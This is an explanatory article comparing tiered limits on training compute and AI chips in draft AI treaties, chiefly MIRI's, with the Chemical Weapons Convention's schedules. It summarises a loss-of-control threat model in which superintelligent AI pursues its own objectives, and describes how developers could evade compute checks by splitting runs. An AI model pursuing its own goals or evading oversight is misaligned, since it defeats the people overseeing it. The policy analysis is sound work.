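# Tiered limits on training compute and AI chips in proposed international treaties

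## Training compute, AI chips and the idea of a treaty limit

Several draft treaties on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model, and how much specialised hardware anyone may run without supervision. The drafts sort both into tiers, prohibiting the top tier, attaching conditions to a middle tier and leaving the rest unrestricted. This resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which grades chemicals by danger and legitimate use. No AI treaty of this kind is in force.

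The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published one of these drafts in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* describes a fifteen-article agreement that the United States and China would conclude first and other states could join later. It targets superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Because superintelligence does not yet exist, inspectors cannot directly measure compliance with a ban on it, so the draft limits what they can count today, which is the arithmetic operations used in training and the number of chips.

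### Training, post-training and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs the resulting abilities line by line. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the magazine Persuasion that engineers "essentially grow" these systems out of data, and that their inner workings stay opaque even to the people who built them.

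The first long training run produces a model that is good at continuing text and not much else. Developers then do post-training, which includes fine-tuning (more training on a smaller set of chosen examples) and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts. Post-training also changes the model's parameters, and the MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit for it.

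Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies. It does not change the model's parameters, and it continues for as long as people use the model. The compute it uses does not count toward a threshold on training compute.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and the hardware

All of this work consists of multiplications and additions on numbers stored in "floating-point" form, a computer format for numbers with fractional parts. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The speed of a chip or group of chips is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Training compute relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed, and confusing the two leads to misreading the thresholds in the drafts.

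An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of these multiplications in parallel, with fast memory close by to supply the data. The usual reference chip is NVIDIA's H100, which reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, meaning each number takes up sixteen binary digits. Less precise numbers allow higher speeds. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Because chip models differ, the drafters convert them into H100-equivalents. A cluster is a set of AI chips with links fast enough for them to share one job. The MIRI draft would regulate clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

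A run's training compute is the cluster's theoretical speed multiplied by the running time and the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest waiting for data from memory or from one another.

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

Running 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. The MIRI draft would prohibit all training above that level. MIRI cites an estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times as much compute to train.

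The same total compute could come from 100 chips in 300 days or from 10,000 chips in three. A limit on cluster size therefore slows developers down without capping what they can eventually train, and a limit on training compute is hard to check if nobody knows where the chips are. This is the practical reason for putting both limits in one treaty.

Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training the usual kind of language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token in the data, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 20 billion × 8 trillion FLOP, which is again close to 10²⁴. An inspector could compare this figure with the one from the hardware records, and a large difference would need explaining.

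Hardware appeals to the drafters because few firms make it. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Large data centres also draw as much power as a small city, and Miotti, writing in Persuasion, cites a demonstration in which the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to map the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Such images can show that a building exists and is growing, but not what the chips inside are computing, so a treaty also needs to require inspections or record-keeping inside the building.

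### Four kinds of duty

Treaties bind states, so a state that accepts a limit on training must then impose it on the companies and laboratories in its jurisdiction, normally by law.

A prohibition obliges a state not to do something and not to let anyone under its jurisdiction do it. Article IV of the MIRI draft imposes both duties. A declaration is a state's report to the treaty body, the organisation that administers the agreement, about an activity, a facility or a stock. A state that has only a duty to declare may go ahead once it has done so. Under licensing, the developer must wait for approval, and whoever grants it can also refuse it or attach conditions. Monitoring means observing the activity as it happens, through people on site, sensors or computer logs, to check that it matches what the state declared and what the licence allows.

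A single tier can impose several of these duties. The MIRI draft would require a training run above 10²² FLOP to be reported, then approved by American and Chinese inspectors, and then supervised by the treaty body, which could pause the run if it found something alarming. A more modest treaty could require only the report.

A single cap would be simpler to write and cheaper to run than a tiered limit, but a developer could get close to it without telling anyone. In the 1,000-chip example, suppose the treaty says only that training must not exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer begins a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The run is legal, does not have to be reported, and finishes after about 26 days. Three more days would take it over the cap, and the treaty body would learn of the breach only afterwards, if at all. If the treaty also set a lower threshold at 10²² FLOP, the cluster would pass it in the first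 seven hours. The developer would therefore have to declare the run before starting, and inspectors would be in place long before the total got near the cap.

A middle tier also lets a treaty body license large runs case by case, so it can approve one with a good purpose, such as training a medical model, that a flat cap would block. But it also brings many more runs under review. Nobody will want to stop most of these runs, yet their developers will have to show code and data to outsiders, some of whom work for a rival state.

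### Why the drafters want limits, and who objects

Loss of control is the main concern behind the MIRI draft. MIRI holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it, and the preamble states that the agreement's primary purpose is to reduce the risk of extinction. In Persuasion, Miotti similarly argues that developers can test what a model does without knowing how it works, and that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives, whereas a nuclear weapon is used only when a human decides to use it. MIRI and Miotti both advocate a ban, and their arguments concern systems that nobody has built yet. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, makes a weaker claim. It wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026 that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them, a view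 it called highly uncertain. The Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute's finding of "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

People could also misuse AI systems that remain under human control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who is not a treaty drafter, lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks of AI in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Miotti, writing in Persuasion, expects better algorithms and chips to reduce the resources needed to build superintelligence, possibly until terrorists can assemble them. He wants states to act while building it still takes a large industrial plant. Misuse is a less direct reason to limit training than loss of control is, because a developer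 can also address misuse after training by restricting access. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model could carry out cyberattacks.

The drafters argue that national laws would not be enough because states are racing one another. MIRI describes a coordination problem in which no state gains from a superhuman machine that goes rogue, but AI brings advantages on the way there, so a state that holds back alone falls behind. Companies report the same pressure. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and two months later it cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on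 AI, was more critical, telling the Security Council that the race "is the product of choices", as Scripps News reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). MIRI also fears that a state might bomb or sabotage a rival's project to stop it. It offers verified limits as an alternative, although its draft would permit narrow cyber and military operations as a last resort.

Others reject limits of this kind. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that careful developers can build AI safely. He does want a slower pace, with legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safety was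 unachievable. Much of his disagreement with MIRI is therefore about whether present methods can produce a safe system at all. The American government objects to the institutions. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports a White House official's statement that Washington would press the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, not to establish new AI oversight bodies. A tiered treaty would need such a body to receive the declarations.

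### The political position in late 2026

No treaty limits training compute or AI chips, and no government has announced negotiations on one. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, Scripps News reports. Days later he and President Xi Jinping set up a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed the same month, recommends controls and audits but does not require them; Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that its operative words are "believe"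 and "should". On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after a summit in Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when they would be set, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes, and at the same briefing he said that only older American chips should go to China. Britain, which leads the G20 in 2027, wants members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at the summit that November, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham's principles for the compact include human control and independent verification of AI development,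 The Straits Times reports.

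## How the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules work

The tiers in the AI drafts resemble the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas are also used to make plastics, pesticides and inks, so the convention's negotiators could not simply outlaw the chemicals. They wrote a broad ban that depends on what a chemical is for, and added three lists, called schedules, that determine what states must report and which factories inspectors visit.

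The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty. The official text, the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, sets out the prohibition in Articles I and II, lists the schedules in an Annex on Chemicals, and gives the quantities and inspection rules in a Verification Annex.

### The general purpose criterion

Under Article I, a state may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article II defines these weapons broadly. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. A precursor is any chemical reactant used at any stage of making a toxic chemical. All toxic chemicals and precursors count as chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent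 with that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

The convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits their use for protection against toxic chemicals, for military purposes that do not depend on toxicity, and for law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas to control riots, but Article I forbids armies from using it as a method of warfare. Article VI gives member states the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes.

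The condition about types and quantities matters because intentions are hard to inspect. A defence laboratory might keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, and that amount fits the purpose, but several tonnes would be a chemical weapon whatever the laboratory claimed it was for.

The criterion covers even chemicals that appear on none of the schedules, such as chlorine, which water companies and plastics manufacturers use in enormous amounts. German forces released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, and a state that did the same today would be using a chemical weapon. According to the introduction to the lists in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The ban applies to a newly invented poison without anyone having to list it.

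The criterion alone gives inspectors little to work with, because almost any large chemical works holds something toxic. The schedules narrow the search.

### What puts a chemical on a schedule

Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors. When states place a chemical in a schedule, the annex's criteria require them to weigh its danger against the scale of its legitimate use. A chemical can count as dangerous because it is toxic, has a history as a weapon, or is useful in making a listed agent. The criteria contain no numbers, so states have to use judgement.

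Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no permitted use that states have developed or used as weapons, or that pose a high risk for another reason, such as a structure close to that of a listed agent. It includes the nerve agent sarin, which the annex lists as one member of a family. The family's entry specifies the core of the molecule, names the side groups that can attach to it, and covers every combination, so swapping one named side group for another does not take a chemical off the list.

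Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. One is thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas also used in inks and dyes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may produce in large quantities. It includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, because manufacturers need it to make polyurethane and polycarbonate plastics.

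Phosgene would meet the first criterion for Schedule 1, since armies have used it as a weapon, but its commercial importance keeps it in Schedule 3. UK government guidance for companies (2016) fairly summarizes the three schedules as roughly based on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. The wording of the criteria also weakens from one schedule to the next. Toxicity that "would" enable use as a weapon points to Schedule 1, "could" to Schedule 2 and "might" to Schedule 3. The equivalent for precursors is how far they are from the finished agent. A chemical used in the last production stage of a Schedule 1 agent may belong in Schedule 1, while one used to make a Schedule 2 precursor may belong in Schedule 3.

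The schedules can also exempt a chemical entirely because it has legitimate uses. One Schedule 2 entry covers a large family of phosphorus compounds but leaves out fonofos, an insecticide.

### Quantities and duties

States must report under all three schedules and on large plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. The amounts in the table are annual unless otherwise stated, and a duty applies only when a site exceeds the listed amount.

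| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Unscheduled organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Sarin | Thiodiglycol | Phosgene | Most other carbon compounds |
| National ceiling | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in a year | None | None | None |
| Activity that counts toward the site thresholds | Production | Production, processing or consumption | Production | Production by synthesis |
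| Site declaration | All production sites, except laboratories making less than 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical | Above 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |
| Routine inspection | All declared facilities | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
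| Longest inspection | Depends on the assessed risk | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Transfers | To other member states only, with 30 days' notice | Between member states only | To non-members with an end-use certificate | No special rule |

Schedule 1 is the only schedule that limits quantities. A state may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than one tonne in total. The treaty also limits the amount a state acquires each year to one tonne, including production, imports and withdrawals from old weapons stocks. This is stricter than the OPCW's summary page, *Controlled Chemicals*, which describes the annual limit as one on production. Schedule 1 therefore not only directs inspectors but also limits amounts that the general purpose criterion might otherwise allow.

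The convention also normally requires a state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals to do so at a "single small-scale facility". Each reaction vessel there may hold at most 100 litres, the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold at most 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. These limits make it hard to produce a large amount quickly, and inspectors can check the volume limits by measuring the vessels.

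There are three exceptions. One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. Other facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. A laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year for those civilian purposes is exempt from declarations and inspections. The state must send a technical description of any new small-scale facility or 10 kg facility at least 180 days before it opens. For all of these facilities, it must also report each year on past and planned production and accept inspections and on-site monitoring instruments.

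Schedule 2 has three sets of thresholds because its chemicals differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The threshold is 1 kg for BZ, a drug that causes delirium; 100 kg for the other two toxic chemicals in part A; and 1 tonne for the precursors in part B. Each is one-tenth of the amount at which the OPCW may inspect, according to UK government guidance (2025). States must also declare national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical, including trade with each country.

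A state must declare any site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, but it can report the amount as a broad range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A site qualifies for inspection above 200 tonnes, counting only the Schedule 3 chemicals it makes in amounts over 30 tonnes each. A site making 90 tonnes each of three such chemicals therefore qualifies, with a total of 270 tonnes, while a site making 29 tonnes each of ten does not need to be declared, although its total is 290 tonnes.

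The last column of the table covers the convention's "discrete organic chemicals", which include nearly all carbon compounds. Most are harmless, but according to the British guidance, the plants that make them matter because their versatile equipment could make other chemicals. Chemicals in this class that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have a lower declaration threshold because those elements occur in many nerve and mustard agents. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. Chlorine contains no carbon, so it falls outside even this class.

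Inspections at all these commercial plants aim partly to confirm that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. They are infrequent outside Schedule 2. The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites at random, weighted by geography and what it knows about each site, and gives 120 hours' notice. The yearly limit on inspections in a state, for both groups combined, is three plus 5 per cent of the number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 such sites would therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, while one with 1,000 would receive at most 20, an average of one per site every 50 years.

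Routine inspections cover only sites that states have declared. If one member suspects another of hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection of any facility or location on the other's territory. The inspected state learns the location as little as 12 hours before the team reaches the country, though it can negotiate how much of the site the team sees.

### Transfers between countries

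A member state may send a Schedule 1 chemical only to another member and only for the four purposes allowed for that schedule. Both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days ahead, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state. Transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic use are exempt from the 30-day rule if notice arrives by the time of the transfer.

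Since 2000, three years after the convention took effect, members have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another. This gives a country with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join. Members may still export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, but the buyer's government must certify that the chemicals are for permitted purposes and will not be transferred again, and it must name the end users.

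Exporting and importing states often declared different amounts for the same trade, which can happen even when both report honestly. They had no shared understanding of "import" and "export". A World Trade Organization guide explains that in 2008 the convention's members agreed that both terms mean the physical movement of a chemical from one state's territory to another's.

### From production to inspection: one plant

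Suppose a company plans to make 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2028 at a site that has never handled a scheduled chemical. Thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2, so the plan exceeds both the 1-tonne threshold for declaring the site and the 10-tonne threshold above which the site is open to routine inspection.

The company reports the plan to its government, which must declare it to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins, so by about early November 2027. If the company had decided partway through the year, the deadline would be five days before production started. The declaration lists the owner, the building, the plant's capacity, the expected tonnage, the months of production and the purpose. It also lists the destination countries if the company intends to export the chemical. By the end of March 2029, the government must send a second declaration with the amount the plant made.

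The first inspection must take place within a year of the first declaration of production. The OPCW chooses the date so that the company cannot predict it, and gives the government 48 hours' notice before the team arrives. The inspection can last up to 96 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors check that the plant is not making a Schedule 1 chemical, that production matches the declaration, and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to weapons.

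Suppose the company's records show that it has made 9 tonnes so far, sold 6, turned 2 into another product on site and stored 1. The inspectors can compare these figures with delivery notes and production logs, and look in the storage tank. If the tank were empty, the company would have to account for the missing tonne. The inspectors also take samples and test them for scheduled chemicals that the government has not declared, such as mustard gas.

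Before leaving, the team assesses the risk from the plant, including how easily it could switch to making weapons. That assessment affects how often inspectors return, up to twice a year. The government and the OPCW then have 90 days to reach an agreement on how future inspections will run, unless both decide they don't need one.

At 4 tonnes a year, the company would have the same reporting duties but no routine inspections. At 800 kg, the plant's output would be counted only in the national total. The duties continue for a time after production falls, because the thresholds apply to each of the previous three calendar years. If the company made 15 tonnes in 2028 and nothing afterwards, the site would remain open to inspection until the end of 2031.

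### Changing the schedules: the Novichok agents

An ordinary amendment to the convention needs a special conference, a majority vote of all member states with none against, and ratification by every state that voted in favour. The negotiators made the schedules easier to change. Any member can propose a change to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff and has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends adoption and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a state objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference, where every member has a vote. The Conference seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority, so a single state can delay a change but not block it. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General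 announces the approval.

States have changed the schedules once by this route. The Novichok agents, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret, became widely known in 2018 after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Their chemical structure lay outside the existing families in Schedule 1. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed adding new agents, and Russia submitted proposals of its own. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) dates the Director-General's evaluation of the joint proposal to 14 December 2018 and the Conference's two decisions to 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, almost eighteen months after the evaluation. Since the Conference had to decide, at least one state must not have accepted the Council's recommendation.

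Schedule 1 gained four entries. Two cover families of Novichok-type agents, one covers a single related compound, and the fourth covers certain carbamates, which are nerve agents with a different chemistry.

Novichok agents had been illegal as weapons since 1997 under the general purpose criterion, but adding them to the schedules tightened their supervision. Under the routine industry rules, a plant had to declare an unscheduled chemical containing phosphorus and fluorine only if it made more than 30 tonnes a year. From June 2020, the agents counted toward each state's one-tonne ceiling, and even a facility making a few hundred grams for medical research had to be declared.

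The convention has no specific rules on declarations after such a change, so the OPCW's staff derived them from the existing rules. A declared facility already working with the new agents did not have to stop for 180 days while its government updated the declaration. The government had until 2 October 2020 to report any changes at the facility, along with the plans for 2021. A state opening a new facility still had to give 180 days' notice.

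## Where the comparison between chemicals and compute holds and where it fails

Several AI proposals cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, but mostly for features other than its schedules. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, writes that his draft takes "some principles" from the convention and others from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an earlier AI proposal. He does not say which principles came from which source.

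*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares compute to the precursors of a chemical weapon, and a dangerous AI model to the weapon itself. It argues that a chemical weapon has no civilian use but its ingredients do, so a treaty has to control access to the ingredients. The paper mentions the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in passing, and for AI it proposes a chip registry, production quotas and declarations of data centres.

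Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also liken chip controls to limits on chemical precursors, but they aim to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Their comparison therefore supports tracking chips but has little bearing on capping anyone's training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. He gives the convention and its schedules one short paragraph and uses nuclear inspections as his model for a treaty.

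Of the proposals, the MIRI draft borrows the most from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft's full text, with notes on the precedents for each article. The notes cite the convention for declared facilities, dispute resolution, withdrawal and challenge inspections. Unlike the convention's challenge inspections, the draft's need the consensus of an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. For the training thresholds, the notes cite other treaties, including the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships.

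Neither Miotti's treaty nor the MIRI draft contains numbered schedules, but both resemble the convention in imposing graduated duties. The closest thing to a schedule in the MIRI draft is its system for research, which the treaty body would classify as "Controlled" (allowed but monitored) or "Banned".

Borrowing the convention's structure makes sense if compute resembles chemicals in five respects. States must be able to rank it by danger, rank it by legitimate use, and measure it. It must be something developers need and can't easily get elsewhere. A given amount must also stay about as dangerous as it was when negotiators set the thresholds.

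### Ranking by danger

States knew what sarin does to people when they put it in Schedule 1, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous abilities. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They set the strict threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the level at which they expect danger with the methods of 2025, to leave room for error and for better algorithms. The banned tier therefore begins with runs that they expect to be safe, whereas Schedule 1 consists largely of proven weapons and closely related chemicals.

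Training runs can still be ranked roughly, because more compute generally produces a more capable model when the methods are the same. Scher and colleagues judge that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far been innocuous. This supports giving larger runs more scrutiny, but it does not show where to set a boundary. The chemical schedules also depend on judgement, but the people who make those judgements can use toxicity data and a history of battlefield use.

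The bigger difference is that a chemical's molecular structure determines what it does, and a laboratory can confirm that structure from a sample. A FLOP total measures only how much arithmetic was done, and a run of 10²³ FLOP could produce a general chatbot or a weather model. The convention can list a family of phosphorus compounds and leave out one insecticide, but a compute threshold can't separate two models trained with the same amount of compute.

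The MIRI draft fills this gap by requiring developers to disclose their training code and data for runs above the monitored threshold, and to use only techniques on a whitelist that the treaty body maintains. Unlike the convention's schedules, which list the chemicals that need supervision, the whitelist names the acceptable methods and forbids all others in runs of that size.

### Ranking by legitimate use

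The schedules are based on both a chemical's danger and its commercial use, which can justify different levels of control, as they do for phosgene. With AI, danger and usefulness both increase with training compute, so the largest runs worry the drafters most and also produce the most useful general models.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Many of these are commercial products. By the convention's own criteria, training at that scale has far too much legitimate use for Schedule 1. The drafters can answer that no commercial benefit would justify a risk of extinction, and that their agreement lets people go on using existing models. This argument supports a ban, but it no longer weighs danger against legitimate use, which is the basis of the schedules.

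The MIRI draft instead permits legitimate use through exemptions. The treaty body may authorise activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the strict threshold, provided it supervises them. The head of the treaty body decides what is safe, and the United States or China can veto the decision. Miotti's proposal has no such exemption, and its upper limit applies to both civilian and military systems.

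Hardware is even harder to rank by use. The same cluster can run an existing chatbot one day and train a prohibited model the next. Scher and colleagues also find no "bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their draft grades clusters by computing capacity. Chemical plants have versatile equipment too, but inspectors can test samples for traces of a banned agent. A training run leaves no such trace on the chips, and the operator can copy the finished model elsewhere. How inspectors might tell permitted from prohibited computing is a question about the duties in each tier.

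### Measuring the quantity

FLOP can be counted, but the drafts count them differently. Miotti's draft counts operations on 32-bit numbers. The MIRI draft converts operations to their 16-bit equivalent, or uses the raw total if that is higher. If each 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit operations, as in the MIRI draft's measure of chip performance, a training run of 6 × 10²³ 32-bit operations counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ under the MIRI draft. The run would exceed that draft's limit of 10²⁴ but stay under Miotti's limit, which is also 10²⁴. Negotiators could settle this with a common definition, much as the convention's members had to agree on what "import" means.

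Checking the count is the harder problem. An inspector can weigh the thiodiglycol in a tank, but can check past operations only through records. Ansari finds that European, American and British oversight has relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. NVIDIA's H100 has counters that record its operations, but they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware, so Ansari rates them the weakest option against someone trying to cheat. He cites an estimate that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

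A developer might also divide a run. Ansari reports an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that a developer could in theory disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. None of these runs would exceed MIRI's monitored threshold. The convention has a similar weakness, since its Schedule 3 declaration threshold applies to each chemical separately, but those chemicals are different products, while the 58 runs would produce a single model. Measuring training compute is therefore realistic when developers cooperate, but nobody has shown that it works without their cooperation.

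### Need and scarcity

Trade restrictions suit compute better than they suit most chemicals. Chemical plants are common, and many could make something toxic, but the most advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues add that two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Their draft uses this scarcity to give countries a reason to join, much as the convention uses trade in Schedule 2 chemicals. Sales of AI chips between members would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of denial.

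The scarcity may not last. China is building its own chip industry, and Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones. Ansari estimates that the concentration of chipmaking will give governments enough leverage to impose hardware controls until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones.

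The comparison with precursors also fails because using a chip does not consume it. A tonne of thiodiglycol makes a limited amount of mustard gas and is then gone. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, sixteen H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and, if left running, 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. A limit on chips therefore works more like the 100-litre limit on reaction vessels, which slows production without capping the total, than like the one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors also can't check the FLOP performed against the number of chips bought, the way they can check a chemical plant's output against its sales and stocks.

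### Whether a given amount stays as dangerous

A given amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year, whereas a gram of sarin is as lethal now as it was when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run at their monitored threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained at the strict threshold today.

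Miotti calls his thresholds "imperfect proxies" in the treaty text, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect innovation to soon make any fixed threshold outdated. All the drafters provide for revision. The chemical schedules need revision too, but states added the Novichok agents because new poisons had come to light, not because the chemicals already listed had become more toxic.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues goes further and restricts research that would make training much more efficient, because a limit on compute alone would let capabilities grow through better algorithms. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts who may make sarin and how much, but it doesn't have to suppress chemical research to keep those limits meaningful. Much of the MIRI draft's most intrusive content, including interviews with researchers and checks on where they work, is there because of this difference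 between chemicals and compute.

### A general purpose criterion for AI

The schedules can be incomplete because the convention's general purpose criterion covers whatever they leave out. An AI treaty that copied the criterion closely would allow training only for permitted purposes and only on a scale consistent with them. The condition about scale would be useful if, for example, a hospital group said it was building a scan-reading model but asked for a hundred times the compute that similar models had needed. The mismatch would be grounds for refusing the request.

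A developer's stated purpose is a poor test for the risk of losing control of an AI, however. Someone who stockpiles nerve agent normally knows what it is for, but the drafters fear that a developer might create superintelligence by accident while pursuing an ordinary commercial goal. An honest statement of purpose would not reduce that risk. A purpose test is better suited to deliberate misuse, such as training a model to help design pathogens.

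Both treaties instead have a general ban based on what a system can do. Miotti's treaty prohibits human-level AI, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" systems, however much compute was used to train them. The MIRI draft prohibits developing superintelligence "by any means" and defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. These clauses would cover a dangerous model trained below every threshold, just as the criterion covers chlorine. A laboratory can use a small sample to establish that chlorine is toxic, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets MIRI's definition.

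Article II of the MIRI draft avoids this problem by establishing a presumption that any AI development that breaks the limits in Article IV is aimed at creating superintelligence, unless the treaty body has explicitly authorised it. A state caught with a secret run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could not defend itself by saying that it was training a translation system.

The general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical, listed or not, and its application depends first on the chemical's purpose. Under the presumption, purpose is instead inferred from a breach of the limits, so the presumption adds nothing below the monitored threshold, where Article IV allows training without oversight. The text leaves unclear whether the presumption applies between the two thresholds. A hidden run of 5 × 10²² FLOP would violate the duty to report, but it might not count as breaking the "limits".

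Article XII of the draft agreement allows states to take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes, against activities aimed at developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training run over the strict threshold has that aim, even if the developer wanted only a better translation system. Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, and a developer with a harmless project could have applied for an exemption beforehand. But the draft does not say whether a state may rebut the presumption afterwards. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state accused over a stock of toxic chemicals can defend itself by showing that the amount fits a permitted purpose.

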